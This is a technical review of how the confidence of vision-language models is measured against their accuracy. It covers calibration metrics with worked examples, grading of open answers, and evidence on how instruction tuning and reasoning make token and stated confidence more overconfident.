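# Calibration and Stated Confidence of Vision-Language Models on Visual Questions

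## Visual questions, confidence and how calibration is measured

A vision-language model joins a language model to an image encoder so that it can take a picture and a question in ordinary language and answer in text. Its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones, so someone who cannot check the picture has little to go on. A stated confidence would help if it were calibrated, meaning that it matched how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be correct. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) gives a case of harm from poor calibration, in which a model attaches 90% confidence to a wrong diagnosis and a clinician forgoes laboratory tests or delays the right treatment.

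### Closed and open questions

An early dataset of visual questions, *VQA* (2015), has two versions. In the multiple-choice version a model picks from a list of candidate answers, and in the open-ended version it writes its own. Later work keeps this division, calling a question closed if it offers fixed options or asks for a yes or no, and open if it takes a free-form reply. In practice, datasets apply these labels differently. Among medical datasets, SLAKE classifies "Which organ is abnormal, heart or lung?" as closed, while VQA-RAD classifies everything except yes/no questions as open. Byun and colleagues treated only yes/no questions as closed in their study.

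Sensible confidence levels depend on the question format. Blind guessing gets about half of balanced yes/no questions right, so confidence far below 50% rarely makes sense for them. A blind guess at an open question is nearly always wrong, so much lower confidence can be reasonable. The format also affects how hard the answers are to grade.

### The parts of a vision-language model

Most current models have three parts. The image encoder, a network pretrained on large collections of pictures with text, cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projection layer converts those lists into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the question as one sequence and produces its answer token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In the notation of Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026),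 in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, slightly simplified, the encoder $E$ maps an image $x$ to patch vectors, the projector $P$ maps these to $Z = P(E(x))$, and the language model $f$ gives every possible answer $a$ to a question $q$ a probability:

$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid Z,\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ is the language model's numerical representation of the question. The parts can differ greatly in size. Lee and colleagues used a projector of 50 million parameters to connect an encoder of about 400 million to a language model of 743 billion, and trained only the projector.

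The simple version of this design goes back to LLaVA, the model of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), in which a single trainable matrix connects the encoder to the language model. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes LLaVA's two training stages. The first trains only the matrix and keeps the encoder and language model frozen. The second trains both the matrix and the language model on requests about images paired with good replies. Newer systems use more elaborate versions of this scheme. In Qwen3-VL (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*), a two-layer network compresses each block of two by two patch vectors into one visual token. The first training stage again updates only the connecting network, on about 67 billion tokens, and later stages update the whole model.

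Some models have no visual encoder and pass lightly processed image patches straight to the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, found that these models need more training compute to match the performance of models with an encoder on multimodal data. Extrapolating from their runs, they predict that the difference disappears at around $10^{22}$ operations, well within the compute budgets of large developers, but that captioning and reading text in images will require considerably more compute.

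A language model can answer many visual questions without the picture. Lee and colleagues ran each test a second time without the images. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark where random choice scores 12.2%, their largest system scored 56.8% with the pictures and 42.3% without. On the accounting questions of a related benchmark, the pictures raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%, but on the art questions accuracy was higher without them, at 63.3% compared with 56.7%. Even when a model's high confidence is justified, it may therefore depend heavily on the wording of the question.

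### Two kinds of confidence

Token confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to its answer tokens, such as "yes" or "no". Stated confidence is a number that the model writes in its reply when prompted for one, such as "Confidence: 90%". Instead of using either measure, some studies ask the model the same question many times. Byun and colleagues did this for their main comparison, asking each question 20 times and using the share of answers that matched the most common one as the confidence.

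The same calibration measures work for all of these. They require a confidence between 0 and 1 and a verdict of right or wrong for each question.

### Calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

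No finite test can verify calibration exactly, because confidence can take any value in its range and few answers share exactly the same value. Researchers usually group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

Suppose a model answers 100 visual questions. It gives 60 of the answers at 95% confidence and gets 42 of them right (70%). It gives the other 40 at 80% confidence and gets 20 of them right (50%). Its overall accuracy is 62%.

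A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point or bar per group of answers. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The example has two points, at (0.95, 0.70) and (0.80, 0.50), and both lie below the diagonal, where accuracy is lower than confidence. The diagram does not show how many answers are in each group, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few questions.

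Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number and puts the group sizes back in. It divides the confidence scale into $M$ bins of equal width, takes the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the distances with each bin weighted by its share of the $N$ answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

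With ten bins, the example's two groups fall into separate bins. The first contributes 0.60 × |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.15 and the second 0.40 × |0.50 − 0.80| = 0.12, so the ECE is 0.27. The model's confidence therefore differs from its accuracy by 27 percentage points on average.

ECE gives no direction. A model that is too timid by 27 points gets the same score as one that is too bold by 27. The overconfidence gap supplies the sign:

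$$\text{gap} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

In the example, mean confidence is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.89 and accuracy is 0.62, so the gap is +0.27. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) call this gap net calibration error in *Overconfidence is Key*, but they subtract confidence from accuracy, so negative values in their tables mean overconfidence.

That gap and ECE agree in the example is no accident. The gap is the same weighted sum over bins as ECE, only without the absolute-value signs:

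$$\text{gap} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big)$$

The absolute gap never exceeds ECE, because overconfidence in some bins can cancel underconfidence in others when computing the gap but not when computing ECE. The two are equal exactly when every bin that holds any answers errs in the same direction. If 38 of the 40 answers in the second group were right instead, that group would be underconfident, with 95% accuracy at 80% confidence. The first group would still add 0.15 to both measures, but the second would add 0.06 to ECE and subtract 0.06 from the gap. ECE would then be 0.21 and the gap 0.09.

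Both situations occur with real models. When Byun and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on medical images, the gap and the ECE were nearly equal for every model, so almost all the error was overconfidence. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters had a gap of 0.338 and an ECE of 0.340, and the two figures differed most for a model with a gap of 0.298 and an ECE of 0.316. In a text-only test by Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, where models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, GPT-3.5 had a mean stated confidence of 76.9% and an accuracy of 77.0%, but its ECE was still 3.55 percentage points. Because the size of the gap cannot exceed the ECE, comparing the two can also help check published tables. For GPT-4 on a task of finding names in sentences, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro report an ECE of 2.53 and a net error of −2.58, which cannot both be exact.

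### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence scores don't help users decide which answers to trust. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, imagine a model that outputs a probability of 0.5 for every picture in a set that is half dogs and half cats. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs don't distinguish dogs from cats. Similarly, if the model in the running example gave 62% confidence for each of its 100 answers, its confidence would equal its accuracy and its ECE would be 0, but a user who wanted to send the doubtful answers to a human couldn't use the scores to identify them.

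AUROC measures the missing ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Write $c_i$ for the confidence of answer $i$, and let $R$ and $W$ be the sets of right and wrong answers:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|} \sum_{i \in R} \sum_{j \in W} \Big(\mathbf{1}(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(c_i = c_j)\Big)$$

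The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

The example has 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones, which make 2,356 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 42 × 20 = 840 pairs, the right answer has 95% confidence and the wrong one has 80%. In another 42 × 18 + 20 × 20 = 1,156 pairs, both answers have the same confidence, and each of these ties counts as half. AUROC is therefore (840 + 578) / 2,356, or about 0.60, so the model's confidence gives only a little information about which answers are right. If the model gave every answer 62% confidence, every pair would be a tie and AUROC would be 0.5.

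The Brier score responds to both properties at once. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Before averaging, a right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.9025, so confident mistakes account for most of it. The average over the 100 answers is about 0.30. Assigning 62% confidence to every answer gives a better score, about 0.24, even though it does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

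The reason is that the Brier score, as Kumar and colleagues note, is the sum of the squared calibration error and a remainder that depends on how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. For the original model, the first part is 0.60 × 0.25² + 0.40 × 0.30² = 0.0735. The second is accuracy times one minus accuracy, averaged over the two groups, which is 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.226. They add up to 0.2995. The constant model has no calibration error, but its remainder is slightly larger, 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. Separating the answers a little lowers the original model's score by about 0.01, far less than the 0.0735 that overconfidence adds.

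Another imaginary model has the same two groups of answers as the original but states 70% confidence where the original stated 95%, and 50% where it stated 80%. A further imaginary model states 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one.

| Confidence on the same 100 answers | Gap | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 60 answers, 80% on 40 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
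| 62% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 70% on the 60, 50% on the 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 99% if right, 98% if wrong | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

Relabelling 95% as 70% and 80% as 50% fixes the calibration completely but does not change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. The last model ranks its answers perfectly but is very badly calibrated. Someone who knew this pattern could set a threshold between 98% and 99% and catch every error, while someone who took the stated confidence at face value would accept all 38 mistakes. Calibration and ranking are separate properties, so a study that reports only one does not establish the other. Calibration matters most to a user who reads a single answer with "90%" beside it, while a hospital that has a doctor review the least certain tenth of a model's answers depends on the ranking.

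### How bins and small samples distort the error

ECE is an estimate that depends on choices papers often mention only in passing, such as the number of bins. Errors in opposite directions cancel when they fall into the same bin. In the altered example, with 38 of the 40 less confident answers right, ten bins give an ECE of 0.21. Two bins, split at 50%, put all 100 answers in the same bin and give 0.09, the absolute gap. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. They also constructed cases in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was smaller in their practical case, a network that classifies photographs, tested after a standard correction of its confidence. With 15 bins, its estimated calibration error was about 0.02, and finer bins showed that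 the true error was at least twice as high.

Equal-width bins have a further weakness when a model is nearly always confident. Most answers then crowd into the top one or two bins and the rest stand almost empty. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, proposed adaptive calibration error (ACE), which sets the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of answers. Their version also averages over all the classes a classifier can choose from. Where each answer has just one confidence, it reduces to

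$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \big|\mathrm{acc}(r) - \mathrm{conf}(r)\big|$$

for $R$ bins of equal size. For the 100 answers and two bins of 50, the upper bin takes 50 of the answers at 95%. The lower takes the remaining ten together with the 40 at 80%. If seven of those ten are right, the bins err by 0.25 and 0.29, and ACE is 0.27, the same as ECE, since both bins are overconfident. The example also exposes a nuisance. Sixty answers share one confidence value, and some arbitrary rule has to decide which ten of them go into the lower bin. Byun and colleagues nonetheless made ACE their main measure, because the confidences of strongly overconfident models bunch up near 1.0.

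Small samples have the opposite effect, inflating ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated model will rarely get exactly 57 of 60 answers right at 95% confidence, and ECE counts every chance deviation as error, in either direction. If the confidences in the example were perfectly calibrated, chance alone would still produce an ECE of about 0.03 on average. Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each, which adds noise. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier, drew a million samples of 200 answers and computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins. The measured error was systematically large even though the true error was zero. ECE can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the number of bins and answers, and the upward bias is worst for the best-calibrated models.

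Roelofs and colleagues also found in simulations that samples of under 500 answers reliably revealed only miscalibration above 10%, and that detecting miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. Some test sets for vision-language models are tiny, such as Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's set of 39 photographs taken in Japan. Byun and colleagues pooled 2,012 questions, which is enough to clearly establish gaps of 0.19 to 0.34 but too few to draw conclusions from a difference of 0.002 between two model sizes.

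Better estimators exist. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins in all their realistic simulations. Their own method also lets the data choose the number of bins, adding equal-mass bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a curve, fitted on separate data, that predicts accuracy from confidence. The estimate of absolute error can be right even if the curve's height is wrong, as long as the curve correctly shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each level of confidence. The signed differences then add up to the right total. The 100-question example is the simplest case, where the gap and ECE agree because the direction is the same throughout.

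### Grading open answers

All of these measures assume that answers have been correctly marked right or wrong. That is mostly safe for closed questions, since a program can compare the chosen option with the correct one. Open answers are harder to grade. A program that looks for an exact match may mark "dog" wrong because the label is "dogs", an example from the survey *Visual question answering* (2025). In answers about medical images, the same structure might be called "left ventricle", "the left ventricular region" or simply "left".

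The older datasets dealt with this by collecting ten human answers per question. *Component Analysis for Visual Question Answering Architectures* (2020) gives the resulting rule:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

Under this rule, "gray" and "light gray" can both earn full marks if three people gave each answer. Contradictory answers can too. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), an earlier review, found questions for which "yes" and "no" both received the highest score. The rule also produces scores of one third and two thirds, which ECE can average, but AUROC needs each answer to be marked either right or wrong. The rule works badly for longer answers because three people rarely choose the same phrase.

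Recent studies therefore often use a second language model, the judge, to grade answers. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and determines whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. Byun and colleagues used a small judge with 4 billion parameters, which agreed with GPT-5 on 92.2% of 500 examples. A human expert labelled 125 of these. Of the answers the judge had accepted, the expert considered 90.6% right, but the judge had accepted only 75.3% of all the answers the expert considered right.

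Byun and colleagues prefer a judge that wrongly rejects some paraphrases, since this makes the accuracy figures conservative. But it also makes the model look more overconfident. In the 100-question example, each right answer that a judge rejects lowers accuracy by one point and doesn't change confidence, so it raises both the gap and ECE by 0.01. A judge with the error rates above would pass about 47 of the 62 right answers and about 5 of the wrong ones. Measured accuracy would drop from 0.62 to 0.52, and ECE would rise from 0.27 to 0.37, with no change in the model. Byun and colleagues found more overconfidence on open questions than on closed ones, and a strict judge biases the figures in the same direction. The effect in their study is probably much smaller than in this calculation, because the expert's 125 examples included all 55 of the 500 on which three judge models had disagreed,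 and ordinary answers are easier to grade.

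## Token probabilities and what instruction tuning does to them

### Token confidence on closed questions

Before a model writes a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For a question with options A to D, only the logits of the four labels matter. The usual method, as *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) describes it, keeps the logits $z_j$ of the option labels $O$ and turns them into probabilities with a softmax:

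$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j \in O} \exp(z_j)}$$

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. For example, logits of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%, so the model answers A with 81% confidence. On yes/no questions, the confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) uses this form for questions about chest X-rays. A lead of 2 for "yes" gives 88% confidence, and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

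The softmax leaves out the probability of any token outside the list. If "yes" has 3%, "no" has 1% and the other 96% is on openings such as "The", the softmax still gives 75% confidence in "yes". Instruction-tuned models are prone to this because they often start with "Sure" or "Certainly". *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) therefore reports the total probability of the valid options next to the confidence. For two of the Qwen models in that study, the total was close to 1, so the softmax left out very little.

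### Token confidence on open questions

An open answer usually has several tokens, and the model gives each one a probability that depends on the tokens before it. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer $y$ of length $L$, as Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, write it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

This product shrinks as answers get longer. One token at 90% gives 90% confidence, but five tokens at 90% each give 59%. A common correction takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities (the reciprocal of perplexity), which brings the five-token answer back to 90%. But the correction can overstate confidence. Suppose a model answers "the left ventricular region" and is unsure only whether to write "left" or "right". If "left" has 50% and the other three words have 100%, the product is correctly 50%, but the geometric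 mean is 84%.

Welch and colleagues compared the product of token probabilities with perplexity on OK-VQA, a set of open questions that need outside knowledge. They judged each score's ranking of answers by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if discarding the least confident answers removes all the wrong ones first and 0 if it does no better than discarding at random. The product scored 0.525 and perplexity 0.498 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and 0.682 and 0.615 for InternVL3-9B. OK-VQA answers average about two tokens, so length does little harm to the product's ranking, and correcting for length with perplexity made the ranking slightly worse.

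The product's other weakness is that it measures confidence in one wording, while answers are graded on meaning. A model may give "sofa" 50% and "couch" 45%. Its token confidence in "sofa" is then 50%, although it gives the shared meaning 95%. Adding up the probabilities of every wording with the same meaning would be better, but there are too many to list. Semantic entropy, which Chen and colleagues used for open questions, approximates this by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they spread over the groups. Another option is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of "yes" as the confidence. That turns the problem into a closed question, but it doesn't guarantee better calibration. Welch and colleagues found that, when models answered without reasoning first, the product had a lower ECE than both this method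 and agreement between samples in 13 of 16 model-dataset combinations.

### The worry from text-only models

There is a good reason to expect calibrated token probabilities from pretraining. A language model learns by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "yes" follows some context in a share $q$ of cases and the model gives it probability $p$, its average loss is

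$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, checked this on Pythia, a family of eight text models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. On next-token prediction, every size had an ECE below 0.1.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that pretrained models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that models further trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer, appear very miscalibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for the same contrast. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF, starting from a LLaMA model with 7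 billion parameters. Instruction tuning worsened the model's calibration, especially when the training data was machine-written, while RLHF left it roughly unchanged. If that holds generally, much of the miscalibration that people attribute to RLHF may come from the instruction tuning before it.

The effect persists in newer text models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared pretrained and tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They computed ECE over the probabilities of all four options, whereas most studies use only the chosen option's. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. ECE rose in all six models, from 0.04 to 0.24 for Qwen3-4B but only from 0.06 to 0.08 for the largest Llama. Adding the chat format, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's,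 raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

### Why tuning might sharpen probabilities

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident. Suppose that on some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that gives A and B in those proportions earns an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while one that always answers A earns 0.60. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, well past the calibrated 60%. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* attributes the miscalibration it found to this kind of collapse. Dividing all logits by the same constant, 2.5, largely repaired the calibration, which suggests that training had sharpened the probabilities fairly evenly. The reward itself can also be biased. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe earlier work in which the models that score replies gave confident ones higher scores whether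 or not they were correct.

The effect of instruction tuning on calibration is harder to explain, because instruction tuning normally uses the same loss as pretraining. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) treats miscalibration as a problem of unfamiliar data, in which a model can be calibrated on its tuning examples but overconfident on a test that looks different. Models were overconfident whichever instruction dataset they were tuned on. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can make a model's internal representations less varied, which theory links to worse calibration on new data, though this evidence is only suggestive. Both studies found that label smoothing, which sets the training target for each token slightly below 100%, lowers calibration error with little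 loss of accuracy. At least part of the miscalibration therefore probably comes from training towards complete certainty.

### LLaVA and Qwen-VL before and after tuning

Chen and colleagues ran the corresponding test with images. They compared LLaVA-1.5, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, before and after the second of its two training stages, the tuning on requests about images. They also compared Qwen-VL with its tuned version, Qwen-VL-Chat. All the questions were multiple-choice, and confidence came from the option probabilities. These are the results on MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning, with the signed gap worked out from the accuracy and confidence figures:

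| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B before | 0.542 | 0.448 | −0.094 | 0.118 |
| LLaVA-7B after | 0.741 | 0.757 | +0.016 | 0.075 |
| LLaVA-13B before | 0.636 | 0.423 | −0.213 | 0.235 |
| LLaVA-13B after | 0.741 | 0.836 | +0.095 | 0.101 |
| Qwen-VL before | 0.742 | 0.604 | −0.138 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-VL after | 0.762 | 0.755 | −0.007 | 0.079 |

Instruction tuning improves ECE for all three models, seemingly the opposite of the result for text. However, LLaVA-13B goes from 21 points of underconfidence to nearly 10 points of overconfidence, and its ECE falls because the new gap is smaller. For someone using the model's confidence to decide whether to trust its answers, the main risk changes from rejecting correct answers to accepting wrong ones.

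The other six datasets show the same shift. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in 19 of the 21 model-dataset pairs. Models were underconfident in 19 pairs before tuning and overconfident in 17 afterwards, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy went from −0.09 to +0.06. ECE improved in 12 pairs and worsened in nine, and its average fell from 0.13 to 0.10. Chen and colleagues concluded from the inconsistent ECE changes that calibration stays fairly stable. That describes ECE fairly but leaves out the quite consistent shift towards overconfidence. Tuning doesn't always harm calibration, because this shift helps models that start out very underconfident.

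Instruction tuning worsens calibration when it raises confidence without a matching rise in accuracy. On MathVerse, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams, tuning lowered LLaVA-7B's accuracy from 23.8% to 21.5% but raised its confidence from 23.5% to 41.4%. Its ECE rose from 0.059 to 0.202, and the other two models' calibration also got worse. The figures for the tuned LLaVA-13B contain an error, since they imply a gap of 0.216 between confidence and accuracy, and the ECE, listed as 0.197, can't be smaller than that gap. Small differences elsewhere in the results deserve little weight. For example, the accuracies on RealworldQA are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 questions, far too few to distinguish an ECE of 0.063 from one of 0.068.

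LLaVA's "before" model is also an odd baseline because its language model, Vicuna, was already a chat assistant tuned on text conversations before the second stage added visual tuning. Some of the early underconfidence probably comes from poor use of the images. When Chen and colleagues replaced the images with accurate written descriptions, the first-stage models became much more confident, but the fully trained ones only slightly more. Qwen-VL is closer to a true pretrained model, and its average gap over the seven datasets moved much less, from about −0.03 to +0.04, compared with −0.12 to +0.08 for the two LLaVA models.

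Chen and colleagues also checked whether learning to use images disturbs a model's calibration on text. They gave four vision-language models and their underlying language models the same five sets of text questions. ECE was lower for the vision-language model in 13 of the 20 comparisons. The model built on Llama 2 had lower ECE than Llama 2 on all five sets, while LLaVA-13B had higher ECE than Vicuna-13B on four. On MMLU, the text-only Vicuna-7B had 59% confidence and 38% accuracy, and LLaVA-7B had 64% and 42%. LLaVA therefore seems to have inherited most of its overconfidence on MMLU from Vicuna. The Qwen comparison is harder to interpret because it sets a pretrained text model against a chat-tuned visual one, so any difference could come from the visual training or the chat tuning.

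### Tuning on medical images

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, suggest that tuning a general model further on medical images may impair its calibration. On closed medical questions, they found an average ECE of 0.44 for a medical version of LLaVA and 0.28 for the general-purpose model Molmo. However, they measured stated confidence rather than token probabilities, and the two models differ in much more than medical training. They did not test any model before and after tuning or report each model's accuracy. Another medical model, MedVLM-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had the lowest ECE in their comparison, at 0.26.

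Sadanandan and Behzadan compared token confidence before and after fine-tuning MedGemma-4B-IT, a medical model that had already been through instruction tuning. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. One version adapted all 34 layers of the language model and another only five in the middle. They trained the five-layer version on 2,000 yes/no questions about chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, with a loss that also rewarded consistent answers to reworded questions. The main evaluation used 861 questions from PadChest, a different collection.

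On PadChest, adapting every layer lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 66.2% and raised ECE from 0.159 to 0.269, while adapting five layers raised accuracy to 91.4% and lowered ECE to 0.111. On 196 new questions from MIMIC-CXR, ECE fell for both adapted versions, from 0.145 to 0.129 and 0.109, although accuracy did not rise for either. That sample is too small to separate these values reliably. The improvement on PadChest may also be unreliable, because five training runs that differed only in their random seed reached accuracies between 52% and 92%.

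In the PadChest test, accuracy and calibration got better or worse together, and none of these results supports a general rule that radiology tuning improves accuracy but worsens calibration. Fine-tuning on text tasks seems to affect calibration just as unpredictably. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers 216 set-ups in translation, question answering and mathematics, and calibration worsened in 112 and improved in 104. A hospital that tunes a model would have to measure its calibration again, preferably on images from another site.

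### Current models and reasoning versions

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL date from 2023, and there seems to be no similar test on images for the pretrained-only versions of current models. The nearest evidence comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who compared pretrained and tuned versions of Gemma 3. The model accepts images, but they tested it only on text, where tuning raised the ECE of the 4-billion-parameter version from 0.06 to 0.38. Welch and colleagues tested the tuned version on four image datasets and found an ECE between 0.30 and 0.58. InternVL3-9B, also instruction-tuned, scored between 0.05 and 0.17 on the same four. Calibration varies widely among tuned models, but without results for their pretrained versions, it is impossible to say how much of that variation comes from tuning.

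There is a comparison for reasoning models. Qwen3-VL-8B comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Thinking version trained to reason at length first. Welch and colleagues computed confidence only over the tokens of the final answer:

| Dataset | Accuracy, Instruct → Thinking | ECE | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79.3% → 77.2% | 0.061 → 0.228 | 0.710 → 0.120 |
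| OK-VQA | 55.9% → 56.0% | 0.199 → 0.341 | 0.525 → 0.110 |
| MMMU-Pro, vision only | 38.1% → 56.6% | 0.485 → 0.433 | 0.450 → 0.357 |
| MathVista | 63.6% → 80.3% | 0.214 → 0.189 | 0.432 → 0.011 |

ECE got worse on two datasets and better on two, but it improved only where the Thinking model made fewer mistakes. A model that gave every answer 100% confidence would have an ECE equal to its error rate. The Thinking model's ECE is within one point of its error rate on pet breeds (22.8%), MMMU-Pro (43.4%) and MathVista (19.7%), so its token confidence must be close to 100% almost everywhere. Its confidence also became worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones on all four datasets, and on MathVista it was hardly better than chance. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* likewise reports that nearly all confidence values from three other models, including Gemini 3 Flash, were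 about 1.0 with thinking switched on.

Welch and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning text. The model usually reaches an answer in that text before writing its final answer, so the final tokens are easy to predict whether the answer is right or wrong. To test this, they masked every mention of the eventual answer in reasoning that Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct had written on OK-VQA when prompted to think step by step, then recomputed the answer's probability. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, random masking made the ranking much worse, so the test is harder to interpret there.

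The probability after one piece of reasoning $r$ is a different quantity from the model's overall probability for an answer, which averages over all the reasoning it might have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

If the reasoning leads to "2 inches" in 60% of runs and "3 inches" in the rest, the model may assign nearly 100% probability to the final answer tokens every time, even though the overall probabilities are 60% and 40%. The overall probabilities can be estimated by sampling several answers and counting how many agree. Welch and colleagues compared answers with and without prompted reasoning in 16 combinations, and reasoning lowered the ECE of this agreement measure in all of them, though the method required generating ten replies per question. Stated confidence may also avoid the problem seen in final-token probabilities, since *Seeing is Believing, but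 How Much?* (2025) found it slightly better calibrated in reasoning models than in comparable instruction-tuned ones.

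## How well stated confidence matches accuracy

### How to ask for a figure

Many companies show users a model's text but not its token probabilities, so stated confidence is often the easiest sign to get of how sure the model is. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) traces the popularity of stated confidence to a 2023 finding that, for text models trained with RLHF, it can be better calibrated than estimates of the models' internal probabilities from repeated sampling.

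The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to add a sentence to the question asking for it. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro asked models to rate their confidence between 0 and 100% and to reply in the form "Answer (confidence%)". In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues had models reason step by step before giving an answer and a percentage. They also tried asking for the percentage in a separate message after the model had answered.

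A prompt can also request several answers with a score for each. Xuan and colleagues used one that requests the model's three best guesses and the probability that each is correct. At most one guess can be correct, so the probabilities should total no more than 100%. But the prompt's sample reply gives 95%, 80% and 50%, which total 225%, and a model that imitates it will be badly overconfident. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring the scores for all candidate answers to add up to 1.

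For counts, a percentage is less informative than a range. A model that counts 24 lanterns when there are 23 is nearly right, but a percentage gives only the chance that 24 is exactly right. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro therefore also asked models for a 95% interval, which should contain the true count 95% of the time, or for a mean and a standard deviation.

In every format, the model writes the figure token by token, like the rest of its reply. Suppose it has given answer $a$ to question $q$ about image $x$. Its token confidence is $p(a \mid x, q)$, but the figure $c$ that it writes next comes from a different distribution:

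$$c \sim p(c \mid x, q, a)$$

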